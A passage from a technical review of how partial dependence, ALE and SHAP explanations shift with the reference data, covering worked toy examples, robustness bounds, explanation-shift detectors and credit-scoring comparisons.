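The search usually produced a drastic change on Pima but often had difficulty doing so on the synthetic data, even though the network there clearly outperformed logistic regression and so had presumably learned something more complicated than a weighted sum. The experiments don't isolate the reason. One possible reason is that two altered features are a larger share of Pima's nine features than of the synthetic data's 20. Another is that the researchers explained the Pima network on its training rows, because the test set was too small, but used test rows for the other two. Pima's smaller number of rows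 is a less convincing reason, since extra rows protect against chance but not against a deliberate change.

These experiments show that the height of a PD curve can be fragile, but they don't measure how often a rising curve goes flat, which is the question the heart-disease case raises. The search built a separate altered dataset to move each point of the curve, so a large change at the median could mean that the whole curve moved up and kept its shape. The experiments also leave out categorical features, such as sex and type of chest pain in the heart-disease data.

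Baniecki and colleagues ran the same tests on conditional dependence, which is the average prediction over only the rows whose own feature value is close to the chosen one. At 3 grams on Dataset A, a narrow window contains only row 3, so conditional dependence is 5 cm, while PD is 8 cm. On average, the changes affected PD less than conditional dependence.

A likely reason is that conditional dependence relies on fewer rows. A window with a tenth of the Pima patients holds about 77 of them. Altering ten of those patients affects 13% of the rows behind the conditional average but only 1.3% of the rows behind PD. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the researchers measured the size of the change by total variation distance over the whole dataset for PD and within the window for conditional dependence. ALE also averages over nearby rows, so it may share the weakness, but they did not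 test ALE against changes in the data.

### Work from 2026

There seems to be no published replication of the heart-disease demonstration from 2025 or 2026. Two papers from 2026 cover neighbouring ground.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ask whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the model's predictions. For PD, they sum the curves of all the features, adjust only the overall level, and compare the result with the model's predictions on held-out rows. On the four rows of Dataset A, this gives 6.5, 7.5, 5.5 and 6.5 cm, while the model predicts 7, 9, 5 and 5 cm. The summed curves reproduce about 55% of the variance in the predictions.

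They prove that summed PD curves are the best possible summary of this additive kind when the features are independent, and that this no longer holds when the features depend on each other. Across 13 real datasets, 9 artificial designs and four types of model, SHAP did slightly worse than PD where features were independent and better on real data with dependent features. Nobody had tampered with these datasets, so the relationships between features were enough to change which method described the model best. But the experiments don't replace the reference data while keeping the model fixed, so they can't confirm the 2021 result.

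Heiß and colleagues do hold models fixed and redraw the reference data, but always from the same distribution. In one test, they deliberately overfitted boosted trees to an artificial formula. For a feature with interactions, the variance of the PD estimate between draws was 0.0029 with 1,250 rows and five times as high, 0.0146, with 250 rows. For ALE, subtracting their model variance from the total leaves about 0.6 and 3.1, roughly 200 times the PD variance. With well-tuned trees, the ALE figures fell to about 0.01 and 0.07.

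ALE is therefore the less dependable curve on a dataset of about 300 patients, especially if the model has overfitted. This result is weak evidence about reference data from a different population, and Heiß and colleagues leave shifts between the training and reference data to future work.

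## Equal marginals and a changed correlation

The heart-disease classifier has no simple formula, so it is hard to see which change in the rows flattened the curve. A made-up model with three features shows the mechanism exactly. Changing one correlation reverses the model's curve but leaves every histogram and the model's accuracy the same.

### A curve that changes direction

Take the model

f = x₁ × x₂ × x₃

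where each feature is either +1 or −1. Two datasets, called C and D here to keep them apart from the seedlings, have 1,000 rows each. In both, x₁ is +1 in half the rows and is independent of the other two features. In C, x₂ and x₃ agree in 600 rows. In D they agree in 400.

| x₂ | x₃ | Rows in C | Rows in D | Prediction when x₁ = z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 300 | 200 | z |
| −1 | −1 | 300 | 200 | z |
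| +1 | −1 | 200 | 300 | −z |
| −1 | +1 | 200 | 300 | −z |

Every column is half +1 and half −1 in both datasets, and so are the predictions. If the true outcome y equals f, the model makes no errors on either dataset. An imperfect model's accuracy would also barely differ between them. If it were 90% accurate on the rows where x₂ and x₃ agree and 80% accurate on the others, its overall accuracy would be 86% on C and 84% on D.

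The PD value at x₁ = z is 0.6z − 0.4z = 0.2z on C and 0.4z − 0.6z = −0.2z on D, so the slope goes from +0.2 to −0.2.

Neither slope matches that of any row's individual (ICE) curve, which is always +1 or −1, depending on whether x₂ and x₃ agree. In C, 600 curves rise and 400 fall, while in D, 400 rise and 600 fall. If the plot doesn't show how many curves overlap, both datasets produce the same X, because the model is the same. The PD curves differ only because the number of rows on each arm of the X differs.

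Both PD curves correctly summarize their datasets. The correlation between x₁ and the outcome is +0.2 in C and −0.2 in D. The slope of a PD curve depends on the dataset as well as the model, so it may not hold for other rows.

### How many rows must change

Turning C into D requires flipping x₃ in 200 rows, 100 where both features are +1 and 100 where both are −1. The flips cancel out in the x₃ column, so no histogram changes. But 200 rows are a fifth of the dataset, which is not a small change.

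The number of rows that must be flipped to reverse the curve's slope depends on how steep the curve was. Each flipped row moves the slope by 2/1,000 = 0.002, so reversing a slope from 0.02 to −0.02 takes only 20 rows, or 2% of the data. In general, reversing a slope of m requires flipping a fraction m of the rows.

Chance alone could reverse such a weak slope. The individual slopes are all +1 or −1, so with 1,000 random rows the typical error of the slope is about 0.03. If the target slope is 0.02, about a quarter of random samples would give a negative estimate. A target slope of 0.2 is more than six typical errors from zero, so a reversal would point to a different population or a deliberate change.

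### The limit for partial dependence

The 2B × TV limit from *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* takes only a few lines to derive. Write p(o) for the share of reference rows in which the other features have the combination of values o, and p′(o) for that share after the change. Then

|PD(z) − PD′(z)| = |Σ f(z, o) × (p(o) − p′(o))|

≤ Σ |f(z, o)| × |p(o) − p′(o)|

≤ B × Σ |p(o) − p′(o)| = 2B × TV

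The first step removes any cancelling between positive and negative terms. The second replaces each prediction with B, the largest absolute value a prediction can have, and the last uses the definition of TV.

Between C and D, the share of each combination of x₂ and x₃ changes by 0.1, so TV is ½ × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. With B = 1, the limit is 0.4. At x₁ = 1, the PD value falls from 0.2 to −0.2, a change of exactly 0.4. The example reaches the limit because the prediction is +1 for every combination that became rarer and −1 for every combination that became more common, so all four changes lower the PD value. So no general limit that uses only B and TV could be tighter.

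For a particular model, the true change is usually smaller than the formula's limit. Baniecki and colleagues note two easy ways to tighten the limit. The first is to use the largest prediction at the chosen value z instead of the largest anywhere. The second is to use the fact that a PD value always stays within the range of the model's predictions. If the model predicts a probability and the PD value is 0.5, no change in the data can move it by more than 0.5, but the formula gives a higher limit than that when TV is above 0.25.

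The same argument applies to the rise of a curve between two values of a feature, which is often what people care about. For a model that predicts a probability, one row's prediction can change by at most 1 between the two values, so the rise of the PD curve can change by at most 2 × TV when the data changes. A curve that rises by 0.3 can't go flat unless TV is at least 0.15. An analyst with a good estimate of TV could use this bound to rule out a reversal, but TV is hard to estimate when there are many features.

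### The limit for accumulated local effects

ALE averages the model's slope instead of its prediction, so its limit uses L, the steepest slope the model can have. By the argument above, the average slope at a feature value v changes by at most 2L × TV(v), where TV(v) compares the conditional distributions of the other features at v. ALE adds these averages up from the start of the curve, z₀, to the point z. Replacing every TV(v) with the largest one gives

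|ALE(z) − ALE′(z)| ≤ 2L × (z − z₀) × max TV(v)

for curves before centring. Suppose x₁ could take any value from −1 to 1 and were still independent of x₂ and x₃. The slope in x₁ would be +1 or −1, so only a steepness of 1 matters here, and TV(v) would be 0.2 everywhere. The uncentred ALE curve would end at 0.4 on C and at −0.4 on D. That change of 0.8 again equals the limit, 2 × 1 × 2 × 0.2.

This guarantee is harder to use than the one for PD. If someone replaces all the rows in a narrow stretch that holds 1% of the data, TV over the whole dataset is at most 0.01, but TV(v) can be 1 in that stretch. The formula allows a huge change everywhere to the right of the stretch, although the curve can move only within it. Adding up TV(v) along the curve, instead of using its maximum, would avoid most of this exaggeration. Baniecki and colleagues also point out that the limit does not cover decision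 trees, whose predictions jump and so have no steepest slope. This also excludes random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are among the most common models for tables.

### What equal marginals protect

Matching histograms do guarantee something about the explanation, but how much depends on the model's interactions and on the explanation method. In the table below, "fixed" means that re-pairing the values cannot change the explanation as long as each column keeps exactly the same values. SHAP with marginal sampling is the version used for the seedlings.

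| Model | PD | ALE | SHAP, marginal sampling | SHAP, conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, such as x₁ + x₂ | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |
| x₁ × x₂ | Fixed | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| x₁ × x₂ × x₃ | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

For an additive model, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, PD and ALE recover each feature's curve on any reference data, apart from a vertical shift. For x₁, the PD shift is the sum of the other curves' averages, each computed from a single column, and the ALE shift depends only on the x₁ column. The SHAP value for x₁ is g₁(x₁) minus the average of g₁, so it doesn't use two columns together either.

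For f = x₁ × x₂, the PD value at x₁ = z is z × E[x₂], which depends only on the x₂ column. ALE depends on the average of x₂ among rows with a particular x₁. Suppose both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are independent, that average is always 0 and the ALE curve is flat. If their correlation is 0.2, the average of x₂ at x₁ = v is 0.2v, and adding this up gives the U-shaped curve 0.1z². The PD curve is flat in both cases.

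The SHAP values for this model change because they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and the average prediction is E[x₁ × x₂]. With both means at zero, each feature's SHAP value is half of (x₁ × x₂ − E[x₁ × x₂]). Raising the correlation in the reference data from 0 to 0.2 therefore lowers both SHAP values by 0.1 for every case.

With three features multiplied together, nothing is safe. The SHAP values for the case in which all three features are +1 are:

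| | Reference data C | Reference data D |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| x₂ | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| x₃ | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Prediction minus average | 1 | 1 |

For this case, x₁ is the most important feature on C and the least important on D, even though the prediction, the average prediction and every histogram are the same.

If a model has many features but interactions only between pairs, the shape of its PD curves stays the same when the marginals are equal, but their height can change. For f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the PD value at x₁ = z is z × E[x₂] + E[x₂x₃], and the second term depends on the correlation between x₂ and x₃.

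Second, logistic regression is additive only before it converts its score into a probability. The conversion is nonlinear, so it creates interactions between the features. With a score of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, moving x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the average probability by 0.32 on the rows of C and by 0.37 on the rows of D. The direction of the effect can't reverse, however, because the probability rises with x₁ in every row. A PD curve can change direction only if the ICE curves don't all go the same way, and an analyst can check this before worrying about the data.

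Third, the protection is exact only if the marginals match exactly. For the model x₁ × x₂, with features that take the values +1 and −1, lowering the share of +1 in the x₂ column from 51% to 49% changes the PD slope for x₁ from 0.02 to −0.02. Few people would notice this two-point shift on a histogram, and the heart-disease histograms matched only approximately.

### Conditional SHAP and linear models

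With conditional sampling, a change in correlation can change the explanation of even a plain sum. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the case to explain is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0. Marginal sampling gives SHAP values of 2 and 0 whatever the correlation.

Under conditional sampling with a correlation of 0.2, learning that x₁ is 2 raises the expected x₂ from 0 to 0.4. The observed x₂ of 0 is then lower than expected, and the SHAP values become 2.2 for x₁ and −0.2 for x₂. With a correlation of −0.2, they are 1.8 and 0.2. The SHAP value of x₂ changes sign even though the model only adds the two features and x₂ equals its average.

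Some researchers consider it an advantage that conditional sampling uses the relationships in the data, but this also adds a source of instability. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies what happens when the case being explained moves slightly while the data stay the same. With marginal sampling, the average prediction behind a SHAP value can't change faster than the model itself. Conditional sampling adds a 2B × TV term to this limit, because moving the case also changes which values count as plausible for the missing features.

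That term grows with correlation. Lin and colleagues give a formula for bell-curve data. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.2, moving one of them by one unit can change TV by at most 0.32. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives a limit of 1.54, which rules nothing out because TV can't exceed 1. Their calculation also assumes that the software uses the exact conditional distribution. In practice the software has to estimate that distribution, which they describe as complex and error-prone.

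### The explanation-shift experiment

If SHAP values change with correlations that histograms don't show, they could be used to detect changes in the data. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) tested this on artificial data in *Explanation Shift*. They drew 50,000 rows with two independent bell-curve features and another 50,000 in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. The outcome was x₁ × x₂ plus a little noise. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the independent data, calculated SHAP values for both sets of rows and compared the distributions with one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests.

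| Compared between the two datasets | p-value |
|---|---|
| Values of x₁ | 0.33 |
| Values of x₂ | 0.60 |
| SHAP values of x₁ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| SHAP values of x₂ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The column tests correctly found no difference, because the columns have the same distribution by design. The SHAP tests show beyond reasonable doubt that the SHAP values differ.

A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, and with enough rows even a tiny change gives a very small p-value. These p-values therefore don't show that the difference is large. For two samples of n rows each, this test's p-value is roughly e^(−n × D²), where D is the KS distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Here, a p-value of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ corresponds to a distance of about 0.08. The same distance would give a p-value of about 0.03 with 500 rows in each sample, and about 0.5 with 100.

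The formula also implies a real but modest change. For a model that reproduces x₁ × x₂ exactly, with the independent data as reference, each SHAP value is half the product. When the correlation appears, the average SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.1, while the SHAP values have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

It is also a different kind of change from the ones in C and D, because the experiment compares the SHAP values of two groups of cases rather than explaining one fixed case twice. In a longer paper with the same main title, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) specify a version of SHAP for tree models that calculates its averages from row counts stored in the trees during training. The reference data were therefore the same for both groups, and a case with the same x₁ and x₂ would have received the same SHAP values in either. The distributions differ because the second group has more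 cases in which both features are high or both are low.

The experiment shows that a model's SHAP values across many cases can contain information about correlations that the model uses. It doesn't show whether an individual loan applicant's explanation would stay the same with a new reference dataset.

The column tests are also a weak baseline. Calculating the correlation between x₁ and x₂ in each dataset would have detected the change easily, since 0.2 is about 32 standard errors at this sample size. In this example, a KS test on the predictions should also have worked about as well as one on the SHAP values, because each SHAP value is half the prediction.

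### A detector built on SHAP values

Mougan and colleagues define explanation shift as the distance between the distributions of explanations on familiar data and on new data. Their Explanation Shift Detector measures this distance with the classifier test described earlier, but uses SHAP values in place of the original rows. The familiar rows are held-out rows from the same source as the training data, and the new rows don't need labels. The classifier is usually logistic regression, and an AUC well above 0.5 means the explanations have shifted.

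The classifier's coefficients then suggest which features caused the shift. Mougan and colleagues use two artificial examples to show what this method adds to simpler tests. In one, they added 1 to every value of a feature that the outcome didn't depend on. A test on the inputs detected the change, but the SHAP values and predictions stayed the same. In the other, the model was x₁ + x₂ and the two features swapped ranges, so that x₁ went from 0–1 to 1–2 and x₂ from 1–2 to 0–1. The distribution of predictions stayed the same, but the SHAP values clearly changed. A histogram, the simplest input test, would also have shown this second change.

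C and D would be a good test for the detector because neither the columns nor the predictions change. With C as reference data, the SHAP value of x₁ is ±0.40 in rows where x₂ and x₃ agree and ±0.27 where they disagree, so the two datasets have different proportions of large and small values. But positive and negative values are equally common in both, so logistic regression would have an expected AUC of 0.5 and miss the change, as with the rows of Datasets A and B. A decision tree could use the size of the values to identify the correct dataset for 60% of rows, which is the best possible with a TV of 0.2. A tree trained on the original features could do equally well.

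### How the detector compares with simpler alarms

Mougan's 2025 thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares the detector with other methods in two experiments. The first uses artificial data with an outcome of x₁ × x₂ + x₃ and gradually raises the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The second uses census data to predict income and gradually adds people from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each method's score and the true size of the change, so 1 means the score rises linearly with the size of the change. The second column is for gradient-boosted trees.

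| Method | Rising correlation | Rising share of a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Change in the ranking of important features | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Uncertainty of the model | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
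| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The detector does well in both experiments, but it only barely beats the Wasserstein distance, which needs no SHAP values. The KS test on the inputs cannot detect the changed correlation because the marginals are equal, but it does slightly better on the new group. The input classifier's 0.18 probably reflects the same weakness of logistic regression, and a tree-based classifier might have done much better on the same rows.

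These scores also don't measure how small a change each method can detect or how often it raises a false alarm. A method's output can rise in a perfectly straight line as the change grows and still be too noisy to be useful when the change is small.

The detector's result depends on the model it explains. For a census dataset in which half the new rows came from an unfamiliar group, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across combinations of models and detectors. The detectors found hardly any shift with decision trees only one or two levels deep, and more with more complex models. This is intended, but a simple model may not use the features that changed, so a low AUC doesn't show that the data are the same.

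In a more realistic test, the thesis trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and applied them to US states and Puerto Rico in 2018. In the employment prediction task, the AUC stayed below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico, where citizenship and military service contributed most to the shift. This is plausible, since Puerto Rico differs so much from California, but it is hard to score the detector on this test without an independent measure of how far the model's behaviour should have shifted.

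### Whether a shift in explanations predicts errors

People who monitor a model usually want to know whether its accuracy is falling. The 2022 workshop paper concluded that explanation shift could be a better indicator of this than shifts in inputs or predictions. By 2023, Mougan and colleagues had dropped that claim and stated that their method can't predict a loss of performance. The main obstacle is concept shift, in which the relationship between the features and the outcome changes while the features stay the same. A fixed model would then produce the same predictions and SHAP values as before, and only new labels would reveal the errors.

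The opposite mistake is also possible. If y equals f, the model predicts every row of both C and D correctly. An alarm based on their SHAP values would then reflect a real change in the data, but a reader could wrongly take it as a sign of a problem.

Tests by other researchers support this caution. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) tested whether changes in attributions identify the pixels responsible for a model's errors on damaged images. The researchers damaged images in eight ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness. One method matched each damaged image with the most similar original and took the difference between their Shapley values. The researchers then restored groups of pixels and compared the improvement with the importance that the method had given those pixels. The correlation was between 0.01 and 0.32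 on handwritten digits, and between −0.01 and 0.12 on three other image collections.

The study's own method did much better, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.82. It divides up the estimated change in the model's error instead of the change in its prediction, using labels from the matched originals. This works only if the damage doesn't change the correct label, which is a reasonable assumption for fog on a camera but much less so for a changing population. The experiment also concerns which pixels within an image are responsible, so it doesn't directly test an alarm for a whole dataset.

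The timing of the alarm also matters. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) measured it in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, using a fixed model that classifies graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A second model scored how important each edge was to the prediction. The aim was to anticipate failures of the classifier's prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

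They first had to separate the effects of the data from those of the model, a problem that PD also has. When an edge disappears from some graphs, its total importance falls, even if the model relies on it just as much where it is present. Comparing edges by their position in a list also gave a false signal, since renumbering the points was enough to move the score by 0.69. They fixed this by grouping edges by their role in the network.

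In four kinds of gradual change, with 30 runs each, the explanations changed 8 to 14.5 steps before the prediction sets failed when both corrections and two kinds of alarm were used. The main alarm tracks the total importance of the edges that mattered originally. It gave no warning before a sudden change, and it did not go off in any of the 30 runs of a harmless change. It also missed all 30 runs in which the number of background edges grew, although the prediction sets failed every time. The second alarm, which tracks how importance is spread across roles, detected that change.

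A warning was possible only when the model could recognise a graph from either of two patterns. When one pattern faded, the model's attributions moved to the other while its predictions were still correct. Of 30 models trained in the same way, 18 could use the other pattern well enough, and their median warning time in one kind of gradual change was 20.5 steps. For the other 12, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps too late.

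Szandala and Raczkowski tested a simpler alarm that used only the number of edges each point had, without explanations. When they set every alarm's threshold to avoid false alarms on the harmless change, the simpler alarm gave 8 steps of warning and the main explanation alarm gave 3. The simpler alarm also detected the growth in background edges. On real transaction networks, however, it raised false alarms when nothing had changed, while the main explanation alarm did not. The main explanation alarm also detected an artificial change in these networks 27 steps ahead, but none of the alarms that work without labels gave any warning when a real market shut down abruptly.

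## One person explained against different reference groups

Few people would notice the change in correlation between Datasets C and D. An analyst can also change an explanation openly, by comparing the same person with a different group. The analyst is then asking a different question about the same model.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats SHAP values as explaining why the model gave this prediction rather than the average one. A different reference group has a different average, so the difference between the prediction and the average also changes.

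### A loan applicant and a goalkeeper

Woźnica and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on ten features from a public credit dataset to predict whether a customer would fall behind on a loan. They picked a customer who had defaulted but whose prediction from the model was close to the median, and compared this customer with three groups.

| Reference group | SHAP values for the same customer |
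|---|---|
| All applicants | Monthly income matters most |
| Customers who repaid | Monthly income matters most |
| Customers who defaulted | Income matters less than credit utilization and payments over 90 days late, and utilization changes sign |

Credit utilization is the share of available credit that a customer is using. The results for all applicants and for payers are similar because most applicants in the dataset repaid. The paper describes the model's output as the probability of delinquency but then discusses effects on the probability of repaying, so it is unclear whether each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, although the change of sign occurs under either reading.

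Woźnica and colleagues recommend that the bank compare the customer with defaulters. This comparison shows how the customer differed from others who defaulted, so it makes sense if the bank wants to know why the model missed this customer. A customer who wants to know how to get a loan needs the comparison with people who repaid.

Their second example is the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose market value they predicted from ratings in the FIFA video game. His rating for goalkeeping reflexes is 82.

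| Reference group | Contribution of reflexes to the predicted value |
|---|---|
| All players | Positive, and the largest of any feature |
| All goalkeepers | Positive but smaller |
| Highest-valued goalkeepers | Negative |

Most footballers are not goalkeepers and have poor goalkeeping reflexes, so the comparison with all players mainly reflects Lodygin's position. The best goalkeepers have ratings above 82. All three explanations are correct, but only the comparison with the best goalkeepers points to reflexes as something to improve. The paper also plots the ICE curve for reflexes, which is a more direct guide because it gives the predicted value at every possible rating.

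### A credit score worked by hand

To show that complex models were not to blame, Woźnica and colleagues repeated the exercise with a simple formula:

score = 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings

As before, each marginal SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the customer's value and the group's average. The paper lists savings first and wages second, with averages of (25, 40) for defaulters and (75, 60) for payers, and values of (40, 35) for the customer. It reports that, compared with the whole population, wages raise this customer's score and savings lower it.

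Those signs don't match the numbers as printed. Wages of 35 are below the average of both groups, so they would lower the score against any mix of the two. The labels are probably swapped in the paper, because the signs are correct if wages come first in each pair. The customer would then have wages of 40 and savings of 35.

If p is the share of payers in the population, average wages are 25 + 50p, and the SHAP value of wages is 5/3 × (15 − 50p). This is positive when p is less than 30%. The paper doesn't give the share of payers, but it mentions a large share of defaulters. The table assumes 20% payers.

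| Reference group | Average wages | Average savings | SHAP value of wages | SHAP value of savings | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 25 | 40 | +25.0 | −3.3 | +21.7 |
| Everyone, 20% payers | 35 | 44 | +8.3 | −6.0 | +2.3 |
| Payers | 75 | 60 | −58.3 | −16.7 | −75.0 |

Wages are the customer's strongest point compared with everyone and their weakest compared with payers. This difference depends only on the averages, so it would be obvious from a histogram, unlike the difference between C and D.

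The SHAP values against everyone are a weighted average of those in the other two rows. For wages, 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × (−58.3) = 8.3. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that, for any model with marginal sampling, the SHAP value against a group is the average of the SHAP values against each of its members.

Such an average can hide contributions that cancel out. If 30% of the population were payers, the SHAP value of wages would be exactly zero, even though wages matter more than savings in the comparison with either group. Merrick and Taly found a similar effect in a model of hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of day contributed only 3 on average, but it had the largest contribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with a single reference hour.

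*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that the average prediction may not resemble a real case. In a reference group with 20% payers, the average score is 87.7, but hardly anyone scores near that because defaulters' scores cluster around 68 and payers' around 165. The customer in the example, who scores 90, is an exception.

### Choosing a group for a rejected applicant

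Merrick and Taly argue that the person who wants the explanation should deliberately choose the reference group. For example, a student who got a B+ would learn more from comparing their work with A− work than with the whole class's work.

They tried this on a model that predicts loan defaults from five features, using data from the lender Lending Club. The model gave a high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, too high for a loan.

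| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address feature | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The gap to explain grows by 0.09, and 0.07 of that is attributed to three features that seemed irrelevant in the comparison with all applicants. The 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.0007, so these changes are not sampling noise. Recently opened accounts are the main reason for the rejection in both columns, so the choice of reference group doesn't always overturn an explanation.

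Comparing a declined applicant with "accepted applicants" still leaves the exact reference point open. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) lists several options: an applicant with very high values on every feature, one with median values, the closest point at which the model would accept, or the closest such point that differs from the declined applicant in only one feature.

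These choices change the explanation even for the two-feature credit score. When the customer is compared with the average payer, wages explain 78% of the shortfall. When the customer is compared with the closest acceptable point, wages explain 86%, whatever the passing score is. If the lender chose an acceptable applicant with the same wages and higher savings, savings would explain the entire shortfall.

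*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares rejected applicants with real applicants whose scores fall in a band above the cut-off. It puts the features into six groups, so calculating exact SHAP values takes only 64 model runs per reference applicant. But the reference applicants still have to be chosen. The paper considers two policies for choosing them and states that neither follows from the Shapley rule. Even recalibrating the model's scores can change who falls in the band.

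An analyst can also change the reference group without meaning to. Some software saves time by replacing the reference rows with a few weighted cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues point out that this changes the quantity being estimated, whereas randomly sampling the rows only adds noise.

### A change far from the person

In the examples so far, somebody chose a new reference group. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) instead kept the patient the same and changed how the outcome was determined in a distant part of the population. They invented three groups of patients, A, B and C, with 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000 members. Two measurements, X₁ and X₂, predict each patient's response to a treatment.

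In the first version, the response is X₁ + 0.2 × X₂ for everyone. In the second version, group C follows a different formula, in which X₂ matters only through its product with X₁. The researchers explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both measurements are 0 and the formula is the same in both versions.

In the first version, both SHAP values for this patient were positive, and X₁ had the larger one. In the second, X₁'s value rose and X₂'s became negative. The pattern was much the same whether the researchers trained a neural network on each version or programmed the formulas directly, so errors in training don't explain it.

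Unlike in the loan examples, the model itself has changed here, although only in how it treats group C. A single reference patient is enough to show how such a change can affect someone far away. Suppose this patient has X₁ = X₂ = −10, so the original formula predicts −12. Compared with this reference, the patient at zero has SHAP values of 10 for X₁ and 2 for X₂.

If the model's prediction for the reference patient changes to −6 and every other prediction stays the same, revealing X₂ first now moves the prediction from −6 to −10, a change of −4. Revealing it last still moves the prediction from −2 to 0, a change of +2. The SHAP value of X₂ is the average of these changes, −1, so its sign has changed even though the model's predictions for patients near zero have not. The value for X₁ falls to 7.

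### Whether the dependence is a flaw

Gajewski and colleagues call this an inherent flaw in SHAP. People use SHAP to understand individual predictions, and in their view an explanation should stay the same if the model's behaviour near the case stays the same.

A mathematical result supports their concern. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. They proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can be no better than random guessing at showing whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the prediction.

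If a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. When the prediction is 7 and the average is 5, the SHAP value is 2, whether the model's output is rising or falling at that point.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that SHAP always misleads. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to find out.

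Merrick and Taly, like Woźnica and colleagues, take the other view, that a SHAP explanation is a comparison and should change when the comparison group does. The arithmetic supports this view. In the example with one reference patient, the gap between the two predictions shrinks from 12 to 6, so it would be a mistake to keep SHAP values of 10 and 2, which would no longer add up to the gap.

Much of the dispute is about the word "local". A SHAP explanation is local because it concerns one case, but it does not describe how the model behaves near that case. The comparative view is right about what SHAP calculates, though the critics are right that people often use it for something else. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. But the wages example shows that a value of zero can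 come from large effects that cancel out.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of explanation methods. They argue that when two methods disagree, it usually makes little sense to ask which is correct, because each defines importance differently.

### What local alternatives give up

Gajewski and colleagues' method, VARSHAP, replaces the reference group with random noise around the case. It measures how much the spread of the predictions shrinks when one feature stays fixed, and divides the total reduction among the features with the Shapley rule. In their experiment, VARSHAP and LIME both gave stable attributions for the patient in group A.

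But VARSHAP doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For a linear model, the size of each attribution is the squared weight times the variance of the noise, so the customer's own values don't affect it. If the noise had the same variance for both features in the credit score, the attribution for wages would be 6.25 times as large as the one for savings for every customer. A rejected applicant would learn which feature the formula weights more heavily, but not what was wrong with the application.

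The method also depends partly on the dataset, because it scales the noise to each feature's variance in the training data. Wages and savings vary equally among payers, so a training set of payers would give the ratio of 6.25. In the population with 20% payers, wages vary much more than savings, so the ratio would be about 30 or more.

Gajewski and colleagues also compared the methods on three real datasets using standard measures. Three versions of VARSHAP had average ranks of 3.39 to 3.64, where lower is better, and SHAP with sampled reference data was close behind at 3.74. VARSHAP did better on stability and conciseness, but SHAP came first on three of the six faithfulness scores, which measure whether the highlighted features affect the prediction.

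*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposes a middle way called Neighbourhood SHAP, which keeps the SHAP calculation but gives more weight to reference rows that are similar to the case. For a hot day in a model of daily bike rentals, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow neighbourhood gave it a negative one. Warm days have more rentals than cold days, but among hot days, extra heat seems to discourage people from renting.

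The data support this, though only weakly for hot days. The correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 over the whole dataset and −0.08 among days with similar temperatures. The analyst also has to choose the width of the neighbourhood. As it narrows, the values shrink towards zero and vary more where there are few rows. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the values over a range of widths and present their method as a complement to ordinary SHAP.

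### Marginal or conditional sampling

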